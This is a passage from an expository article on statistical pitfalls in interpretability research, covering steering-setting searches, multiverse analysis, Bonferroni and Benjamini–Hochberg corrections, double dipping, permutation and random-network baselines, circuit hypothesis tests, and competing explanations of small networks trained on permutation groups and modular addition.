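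Many researchers steer at the middle layer by convention. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to make two models answer "Paris" to prompts whose correct answer was London. Steering at the middle layer had no effect in either model, but steering at another layer worked. Billa suggests choosing the layer beforehand by applying the model's final output step to each layer's activations and checking how often this already gives the right word.

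Across 24 matched sets of concepts, the highest accuracy on this check predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Across five other, more varied sets, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. Billa plausibly attributes the low correlation to differences between the tasks, but if so, the check may be less useful for comparing the varied concepts that researchers want to steer.

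A steering strength that works in one model can't just be reused in another. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) used ranges from earlier work of 20 to 23 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 3 to 4 for another. It also found that stronger steering can reduce output quality.

Researchers therefore have to search for a strength, and they can set the rules for the search in advance. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded any combination that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, then chose the one that performed best on validation data. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes its search just as clearly, but tested up to 20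 combinations on only five questions each, so its choice depends a lot on chance.

The choice of feature can determine whether a method seems to work. SAE features performed relatively poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had chosen features by the text that activates them, which may have little to do with what those features make a model write. When they strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school". To select features by their effect on output, they amplified each one on a neutral prompt, checked whether the expected words became more likely, and removed features that scored poorly. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average steering score from the 0.191 reported in AxBench to 0.546.

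The filter explains only part of that improvement, because Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 without it in their own setup. A filter also raises the average by leaving out features that are hard to steer with. In another of their experiments, a lenient threshold removed about 60% of features. At this layer, the three more lenient of their four thresholds gave scores between 0.325 and 0.373. The large gain therefore depends on the strictest threshold, which readers can see only because the paper reports results for all four.

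### Running every defensible combination

Instead of defending one setting, a researcher can run all the defensible ones and show how much the results vary. Social scientists call this **multiverse analysis**. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe it in four steps:

1. List the decisions that could have gone differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each.
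3. Combine them, and remove combinations that are implausible or invalid.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.

They applied this to a study that had found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. Six decisions gave 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, as in the original study, but some of the uncertainty intervals included zero. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applied the method to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm is better depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

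A **specification curve** shows the estimates from a multiverse analysis from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), in which AI agents ran the analyses, marks only the three decisions that most often undermined the published result. *IPMAN* (2026) notes that some people use a multiverse to find the range of estimates, and others to learn which choices matter. It argues that the usual plots are poor at showing which choices matter.

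Suppose a researcher has found an SAE feature that seems to represent politeness, and wants to know whether steering with it makes a model's replies more polite. Without steering, 40% of replies are polite. The researcher tests all 12 combinations of three layers, two dictionary sizes and two steering strengths on the same 1,000 new prompts. The invented results below form a specification curve turned on its side.

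| Change in polite replies (percentage points) | Layer | Dictionary size | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10 | 65,000 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 16,000 | 4 |
| +1 | 10 | 65,000 | 8 |
| +2 | 10 | 16,000 | 8 |
| +4 | 16 | 65,000 | 4 |
| +6 | 16 | 16,000 | 4 |
| +8 | 16 | 65,000 | 8 |
| +12 | 22 | 65,000 | 4 |
| +13 | 16 | 16,000 | 8 |
| +17 | 22 | 16,000 | 4 |
| +31 | 22 | 65,000 | 8 |
| Replies incoherent | 22 | 16,000 | 8 |

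A paper that reported only the +31 would be accurate but misleading, because the median of the 11 usable results is +6. With 1,000 independent prompts, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so six of the results are clearly above zero.

The table also shows that layer matters more than dictionary size. The average change is 0 at layer 10, about 8 at layer 16 and 20 at layer 22. The smaller dictionary did better by 1 to 5 points in each of the five comparable pairs. The researcher could fairly conclude that the feature makes replies more polite at the two later layers, by an amount that depends on the strength. The incoherent result belongs in the table too, because it shows how close the best setting is to one that fails. Linde and colleagues observe that published reports usually leave such failures out.

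All 12 combinations rely on the same judgment of what counts as polite, so if that judgment is poor, their results could all agree and still be wrong.

### When some combinations are better than others

Some combinations are easier to defend than others. In the politeness study, leaving out layer 10 would double the median from +6 to +12. Billa's results offer a reason to leave it out, since a direction may have no effect on the output at one layer and a large effect at another. But the results at layer 10 are evidence against any claim that the feature controls politeness throughout the network.

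*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes a similar dispute in social science. One critic, Auspurg, set rules for which analyses are justified, and only about 1% of the 92,160 combinations in a published multiverse met them. The researchers who ran that multiverse replied that what counts as justified is itself disputed. Okubo thinks both sides have a point. In a multiverse on job training, the estimated effect on earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700, and the instability came from analyses that ignored what people had earned before the training. Those analyses had no good justification, so they weren't a reason to doubt the others.

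Okubo proposes stating the competing assumptions and running a separate multiverse analysis for each. The politeness study could have one curve for the claim about later layers and another for the claim about the whole network. Readers who disagree about which claim is interesting could still agree on the results.

Researchers could also add weak combinations to make a rival's finding look fragile, or leave out inconvenient ones to make their own look robust. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering the set of combinations. They also suggest limiting it to the most important decisions, because a full multiverse can require a lot of resources. The 1,152 analyses at the start of this section would require 384 SAEs, one for each combination of layer, dictionary size and sparsity.

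### What a methods section should disclose

Disclosing a search takes only a few sentences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) states that its authors tried eleven groups of layers at three strengths, and kept the setting with the largest effect among those that changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than five points. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) says plainly that its authors chose the steering strength by the best score and did not cross-validate it. A methods section should include:

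- every layer, position, SAE and strength the researcher tried, including those abandoned early
- the rule for choosing the reported setting and the features in the figures, the data used to choose them, and whether the researcher fixed the rule before seeing any results
- the dictionary size and average number of active features of each SAE
- the tokens at which the researcher measured each effect, and whether they included special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text (for one of Google's SAEs, Noël found that including this token changed the share of variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5)

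- each threshold, with the results at a stricter and a looser value
- the size of each intervention, and the settings at which the output became incoherent
- the final score on data that played no part in any of these choices, next to the range across the other defensible settings

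## Counting the comparisons and estimating what chance would produce

A complete list of what a researcher tried also lets readers work out how good the best result would look if there were nothing to find. Suppose a researcher runs k tests of effects that don't exist, and each test has a probability a of giving a false positive. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another, all k avoid it with probability (1 − a)^k. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore:

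1 − (1 − a)^k

If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% significance level is 40% for 10 independent tests and 99.4% for 100. The expected number of false positives is k × a for k tests at significance level a, even if the tests are not independent. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives an example in which 60 tests should produce about three false positives.

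### Two searches with nothing to find

Suppose a researcher looks for a sentiment direction in a network by correlating 1,600 directions with the labels (positive or negative) of 300 sentences, and none of the directions is related to sentiment. With 300 sentences, a correlation above about 0.11 or below about −0.11 is significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore expect 1,600 × 0.05 = 80 false positives.

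The best of the 80 will look much better than that. Chance correlations on n sentences have a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.058 here. The largest of 1,600 independent ones is typically about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, or 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.0005 when it is the only one tested, so a paper that reported only that one would seem to have strong evidence.

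In the second example, a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and tests all of them on the same 100 items, half of them positive. If every probe performs at chance, each gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 32 independent scores is typically about 2.1 standard deviations above average, so the "best layer" would have an accuracy of about 60%. With 1,000 test items, it would be about 53%.

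Both calculations assume independent comparisons, but directions or layers in one network are rarely independent. Assuming independence usually overstates how good the best chance result will be. If the guesses from neighboring layers are nearly the same, 32 layers may be equivalent to only 8 independent ones, and the best would score about 57%. The expected number of false positives is still 80, but they come in clusters, so one set of sentences might give 10 and another 300.

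### Two kinds of correction

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For 1,600 directions, the level becomes 0.00003, which requires a correlation of about 0.24. For 32 layers, a probe needs to get 66 of the 100 items right. The number of tests has to include every test whose result the researcher might have chosen to report, even those left out of the paper.

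The **Benjamini–Hochberg correction** allows some false positives but limits their share. Its target is the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the results called significant. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with (i / m) × 0.05. The last p-value that is at or below its limit counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. Here are ten invented tests:

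| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant after Benjamini–Hochberg | Significant after Bonferroni (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.21 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | No | No |

Some papers, such as *Incoherent Values?* (2026), report adjusted p-values instead. Each adjusted value is the original p-value multiplied by m / i, or the adjusted value at a later position if that is smaller. The fourth p-value becomes 0.018 × 10 / 4 = 0.045, which readers can compare with 0.05. The standard guarantee for this method requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way.

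Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search that produces a list of candidates for further testing, because one bad candidate in twenty does little harm. Makou and colleagues used it for all the tests in their study of copying circuits. Bonferroni suits a paper whose claim depends on a single feature or layer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compared 24,576 SAE features between prompts where GPT-2 small failed the Mary and John task and prompts where it succeeded. Without correction, about 1,229 features would have been significant by chance. The study used Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, because a person would then read the description of every significant feature. This is a good reason, because people can think of an explanation for a feature that is significant only by chance.

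*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses "knockoffs" to control the false discovery rate without p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier receives the features and their knockoffs, and each feature's score is how much more weight it gets than its knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many equally strong positive scores are due to chance. Of the 512 most active features in an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M, 129 were selected for sentiment at a target false discovery rate of 10%. This means at most 11 features can have scored as far below zero as the selection cutoff was above it.

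Enkhbayar suggests that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false. But the 10% target is an average over many repetitions, so this list could contain more. The paper also treats the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, although a feature can miss the cutoff because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The guarantee depends on how well a bell curve describes the activations, and one of the top ten features was active on only 5% of inputs.

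### Double dipping

**Double dipping** means using the same data to select something and to test it, and it is the error behind the inflated brain-imaging correlations. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues found it in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers (42%) that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't think all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not have depended on the affected analysis.

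They demonstrated the problem with a realistic analysis. They picked voxels that differed between any two conditions, using all the data, and only then split the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the type of object a person was looking at and the task the person was doing, each with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well on random numbers, because the voxel selection had already used the test half. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, which means double dipping had produced that result. Accuracy for the object type fell to about 75% but remained significant.

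A researcher does the same thing with a network by choosing the 50 SAE features that best separate true from false statements in the full dataset and then cross-validating a probe on those 50.

In another simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues found an active region with a properly corrected test, then used the same data to compare two conditions that activated it equally. Despite the correction, the comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. The region was real, but its borders included voxels where noise happened to favor one condition. This kind of circular analysis makes data look more like the hypothesis used to select them.

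A researcher can sometimes select by a quantity unrelated to the one being tested instead of collecting fresh data. Enkhbayar, for example, chose the most active features without looking at the sentiment labels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two measures can seem unrelated and still be linked through the noise, so the researcher needs to check that they are independent.

### A permutation test on the largest result

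Bonferroni is wasteful when tests overlap. If all 1,600 directions were copies of one direction, the researcher would really have run one test, and a correlation of 0.11 would be enough, but Bonferroni would still require 0.24. A permutation test measures the overlap instead of assuming the worst. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) traces its use in brain imaging to 1996. For the sentiment example, it works like this:

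1. Calculate all 1,600 correlations with the real labels and note the largest, ignoring its sign.
2. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, keeping each sentence's activations together.
3. Calculate all 1,600 correlations again and note the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffles.
5. Add 1 to the number of shuffles whose largest correlation was at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000. This is the corrected p-value.

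As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest chance result passes the threshold, so the test uses the largest value. Shuffling only the labels preserves the correlations between directions. *PERMUTOOLS*, a software package for such tests, recommends the method because it misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni correction.

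The same procedure works for the 32 layers if the researcher retrains every probe after each shuffle and records the best accuracy. It can also cover a search over token positions and SAE settings if the code repeats the whole search after each shuffle. It can't account for choices the researcher made by eye, or would have made if the data had looked different.

The shuffle also has to account for the structure of the prompts, because it assumes that any arrangement of the labels would be equally likely if the labels didn't matter. If every prompt from a template has the same label, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole templates. Five templates allow so few arrangements that the test can't give a small p-value, which correctly reflects how little evidence five templates provide.

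### Film reviews in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a minimal version of the salmon experiment, using a BERT network with random weights that had never learned anything. The experiment ran 300 film reviews through the network. At each layer, it averaged the activations over each review and found the principal components, the directions along which the averages varied most. It then correlated every component at every layer with the reviews' sentiment, without correcting for the number of tests. Several components were significantly correlated with sentiment. A simple probe on the layers also did better than chance in cross-validation.

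A correction for multiple comparisons should remove most of the lucky correlations, but not necessarily the probe's success, which may not be due to luck. Even layers with random weights turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. That information is in the activations, but it comes from the text and isn't evidence of what the network learned in training.

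The team therefore turns the comparison with randomized networks into a formal test. To get the p-value, they count the random copies that score at least as well as the trained network, add 1, and divide the total by B + 1, where B is the number of random copies. In a sentiment test with 1,000 reviews and 100 random copies, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained network's advantage over the copies did grow in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

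A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained network had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

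The number of random copies limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 copies the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers would need at least 239 copies. A researcher could instead compare the best trained layer with the best layer of each copy.

### What no correction can fix

Chance findings are one of four failure modes in the paper's account:

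- **Estimation error:** the researcher used too few inputs or interventions, so the answer is partly noise. More data help, and corrections guard against false positives.
- **Misspecification:** none of the explanations under consideration fits well. For example, a researcher looks for a single direction when the network stores the property in some other way.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
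- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another. The effect of switching off a head is well defined, but it doesn't establish that the head is where the mechanism is located.

The team considers non-identifiability the main problem and gives a small example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B, or with both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the two single-unit circuits tied. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, while the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Testing both units this way leaves only the circuit that contains both. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

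The paper answers several opposing views. Some people think the field needs better methods more than statistics. The team replies that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. This is partly a dispute about labels, since a critic could accept the reply and still spend all their time on methods. The reply to people who would choose the simplest explanation is stronger, because the example with A and B shows that two explanations can be equally simple. Realists believe that a network implements one true algorithm. The team doesn't dispute this, but points out that realists still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others regard explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, which the team accepts for observations but not for claims that a component causes something. Engineers who care only whether an explanation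 is useful still need a baseline, because without one an explanation can score well on a benchmark while working no better than a random one.

The team exempts exploratory work from these requirements. It also concedes that researchers could define the question in a way that favors the explanation they prefer, and asks only that they report the definition.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, brought formal tests to circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

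- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. The test adds random paths to the circuit, measures the effect of removing an edge from them, and looks for original edges that matter no more than these. It applies Bonferroni across the edges.

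They tested six published circuits. Two came from networks that a program had built to follow specified rules, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a sequence seen earlier) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John sentences | Fail | Fail | Fail |
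| Greater-than (ending a war after it began) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main table lists the circuit as passing the minimality test, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the edges were significant.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a problem, and a smaller dataset is less likely to reveal one. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a problem. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences, so that result is weak evidence. The equivalence failures are clearer, since the Mary and John circuit beat the full model on only 24% of inputs and the other three trained-model circuits did so on 10% or less.

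Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The Mary and John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a large random circuit can still lack one essential edge. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. For the same two tasks, however, replacing activations throughout the model did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. This odd result disappeared when the team replaced activations with zeros, and they concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

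Shi and colleagues found that these circuits are far from random but could be smaller. They could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% in the Mary and John circuit with little loss. They also warn that researchers could p-hack these tests, for instance by trying different sizes of random circuit, and that the results hold only for the original experimental setup.

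*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Shi and colleagues, distinguishes several meanings of minimality. A circuit is minimal in the weakest sense if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it, and in a stronger sense if removing any single component breaks it. A circuit that meets the stronger definition may still contain a smaller one that can be found only by removing two edges at once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) addressed this by testing every subset of edges in 19 circuits of up to 13 edges, but testing every subset is impossible for circuits with hundreds of edges.

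### When effect sizes and interventions matter more

An interpretability researcher might object that p-values are irrelevant because a large effect from a direct intervention is better evidence than any significance test. The objection is right about large samples, where even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. With 100,000 sentences, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value below 0.002 but explains only 0.01% of the variation. Shi and colleagues' independence test has a similar weakness. The greater-than circuit failed it decisively, even though the measured dependence rounded to 0.000.

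The objection is also right when the researcher fixed the prediction beforehand and the effect is far larger than in a fair control. *Circuit Condensation* further trained a model so that fewer edges would carry the Mary and John behavior. The researchers then swapped the information that certain heads carry, according to Wang and colleagues' original account. The answer flipped as predicted in 93% of pairs, compared with 64.5% in the model without the extra training. It flipped in 3% for a random set of edges of the same size and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis. With enough pairs, a p-value would add nothing to a comparison of 93% with 3%.

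An effect size is unreliable when the researcher found the effect by searching. The correlation of 0.20 and the accuracy of 60% in the earlier examples are both effect sizes that chance produced. Interventions don't prevent this problem. If a researcher patches 2,300 combinations of head and position and reports the largest average effect, using the same prompts to select and measure it is also double dipping. The researcher should measure the effect again on new prompts and report the largest effect that the same search finds with shuffled labels or random weights.

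## Testing a proposed mechanism against rival explanations

An effect too large to be chance can still have several explanations. Interpretability researchers usually write their explanation after seeing the results, then search their plots for anything that fits. The explanation nearly always matches the plots because the researchers shaped it to match them. Many of the explanations of game-playing agents based on heat maps probably began this way.

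How far a result favors one explanation over another depends on how likely each explanation made that result. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds of A over B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose A is "this head copies names" and B is "this head copies any noun". Under both, the head should promote "Mary" in the Mary and John sentences. If the probability of seeing that is 0.95 under A and 0.90 under B, the result multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.06, and ten independent results like it multiply them by only 1.7. Suppose the researcher then makes the head attend to "store", and the probability that it promotes "store" is 0.05 under A and 0.90 under B. The odds shift 18-fold toward B if the head promotes "store" and 9.5-fold toward A if it doesn't. Either result distinguishes A from B better than the ten earlier results combined, but a researcher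 who never thought of B has no reason to run the test.

### Three accounts of the same small network

Three teams in turn explained the same kind of network, so it is an unusually good case for seeing how such explanations go wrong. The network's task is to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. The result can depend on which permutation is applied first. If you take the cards 1 2 3 4, swap the first and third, and then reverse the row, you get 4 1 2 3. If you reverse the row first and then make the swap, you get 2 3 4 1. The permutations of a set form a group: combining any two gives another member, the way you bracket a series of them doesn't affect the result, one member changes nothing, and every member can be undone by a member of the group.

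The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five cards and must output the permutation that results from combining them. It should be among the easiest networks to explain, because it has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, there are only 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians thoroughly understand the group these permutations form.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a a square grid of numbers, ρ(a), so that multiplying the grids matches combining the permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Such a family of matrices is a representation, and it is irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller ones. The "sign" representation is just 1 or −1, depending on whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the matrix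 account, the network works in three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal. The total is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

They had four kinds of evidence. The sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores and nearly all of the variance in its input weights. The neurons split cleanly, with 119 belonging to the standard representation, 7 to the sign representation and 2 always off. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss (a measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) changed nothing. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two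 types of network.

One result fitted the proposed mechanism less well than the others. In the standard neurons, ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance, compared with 39.6% for ρ(a) and 37.1% for ρ(b). The answer can still depend on a small component, as the removal experiment suggested, but nobody had yet shown how the neurons do the multiplication.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed in histograms that the numbers going into a neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. For example, the 120 permutations divide into five cosets of 24 according to where they move the top card.

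According to the coset account, a neuron checks where one card goes, for example whether two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. They do if the place where the first shuffle puts the top card is the place from which the second moves a card to the bottom. In the paper's example, one shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the place, and the other contributes the same numbers with opposite signs, so matching places add up to zero. Any other total means that the top card does not end up at the bottom. The neuron passes on positive totals but turns negative ones into zero (ReLU), so a
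partner neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the negative ones. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and more than 99% of the neurons showed at least some concentration on cosets. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, removing the neurons that showed none left accuracy unchanged. They then broke the networks on purpose:

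| Change to the network | Why the coset account predicts a result | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right inputs' embeddings | The two sides store different cosets | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one side | Matching places no longer cancel | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both sides | Matching places still cancel | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | Each neuron now catches every mismatch | 100%, with a far lower loss |

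The last row is the most impressive, because replacing a network's activation function after training normally does harm, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect it to help.

They also reexamined the evidence for matrices. Output scores would match the representations under the coset account too, because, as they proved, counting the cosets that two permutations share gives a closely related number. Weights that are constant on cosets also concentrate on particular representations, and removing the important neurons should hurt performance under either account. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication itself, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. So most of the evidence in the 2023 paper was sound, but it could not be used to distinguish the two accounts.

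Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. A tetrahedron helps to picture it. Each symmetry of a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another, so a matrix that describes the symmetry also permutes four points. For five cards, the standard matrices permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron uses a pair of these points, b and b′, and that all the neurons in a circuit share one direction, a. If x and y are the two inputs, the circuit's score for a possible answer z is:

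score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum runs over all 25 pairs of points b and b′. The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity permutation exactly when z is correct. In that case, bᵀρb′ is largest when b and b′ are the same point, but those pairs add nothing to the sum because b − b′ is zero. The remaining pairs have low products, which the minus sign turns into a high score. A wrong z can move b′ onto b in one of these remaining pairs, which lowers the score for that z.

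A neuron's weights have this form exactly when they both belong to one representation and stay constant on cosets, so each earlier team had correctly described half of the pattern. The point-set account also explains why networks in the 2023 paper learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. This explanation was also fitted after the frequencies were published, but it still counts in the account's favor because neither rival explained them.

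### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues did not want to rest their case on another set of matching patterns, so they used a test called a **compact proof**. The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program receives the weights and the explanation, and returns a percentage that the true accuracy cannot fall below:

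1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a lower limit on how far the idealized network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could change that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible change.

For example, if the idealized network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and the real network's margin can differ by at most 4, the real network must also be right. If the margin can differ by 12, the real network may still be right, but the program can't count that input as correct. A false explanation makes the idealized network a poor match for the real one, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

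Running all 14,400 inputs would also give a perfect guarantee without any explanation, so an explanation has to save work. In the point-set account, the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so a single run checks the idealized network for every input. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

The team trained 100 networks on the five-card task. The point-set account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, and the matrix account could not provide a useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify what the neurons do in the multiplication step. All the networks were accurate, so a low guarantee reflects a gap in the explanation.

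Wu and colleagues inspected the 100 networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier teams described, so without the proofs Wu and colleagues could easily have reported that their explanation covered every network.

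They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, so Stander's results are some evidence for it, but they do not distinguish it from rival explanations.

A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning a verbal description into a program involves choices. Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for both their own account and the coset account, and they admit that some of their assumptions in the coset program may be stricter than necessary. A supporter of the coset account might write a better one. A high guarantee doesn't have this problem, since no choice by the programmer can make a valid proof overstate the accuracy.

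Later theory supports part of this explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron toward a single irreducible representation, and that its input and output weights line up in the way Wu and colleagues had observed. They derived this result from the mathematics of training rather than fitting it to one set of trained weights. But the proof concerns networks that train on every possible question and square their inputs, whereas the networks above use ReLU. It also does not cover the small sets of points.

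Compact proofs are still far from practical for language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls them a gold standard, but notes that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, made a start by proving bounds on how far SAEs and similar networks can differ from the language model they stand in for when someone replaces words with synonyms. They have to treat each layer separately because their method doesn't yet scale to a whole model. The bounds also concern how accurately the SAE copies the activations, so they wouldn't settle a dispute like the one about cosets.

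### Clock, pizza and a single algorithm

Sometimes rival explanations turn out to be versions of one another. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours, so 7 + 8 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. Networks trained on this task place the numbers around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two ways to compute the sum from these positions. A "clock" network adds the two angles, which requires it to multiply its inputs. A "pizza" network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network only has to identify the line, which it can do using absolute values.

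McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are forms of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of similar numbers, an "approximate coset", and the network combines several groups to find it. A description this general risks fitting anything, but it also predicted that the number of groups would grow with the logarithm of the size of the circle, and the team confirmed this for a wide range of sizes.

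Later that year, the same researchers and others went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that the 2023 team had published. The activations going into the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which had been the distinguishing feature of a pizza network. They conclude that the clock mechanism could work in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, researchers had been trying to explain a difference between two networks that worked the same way.

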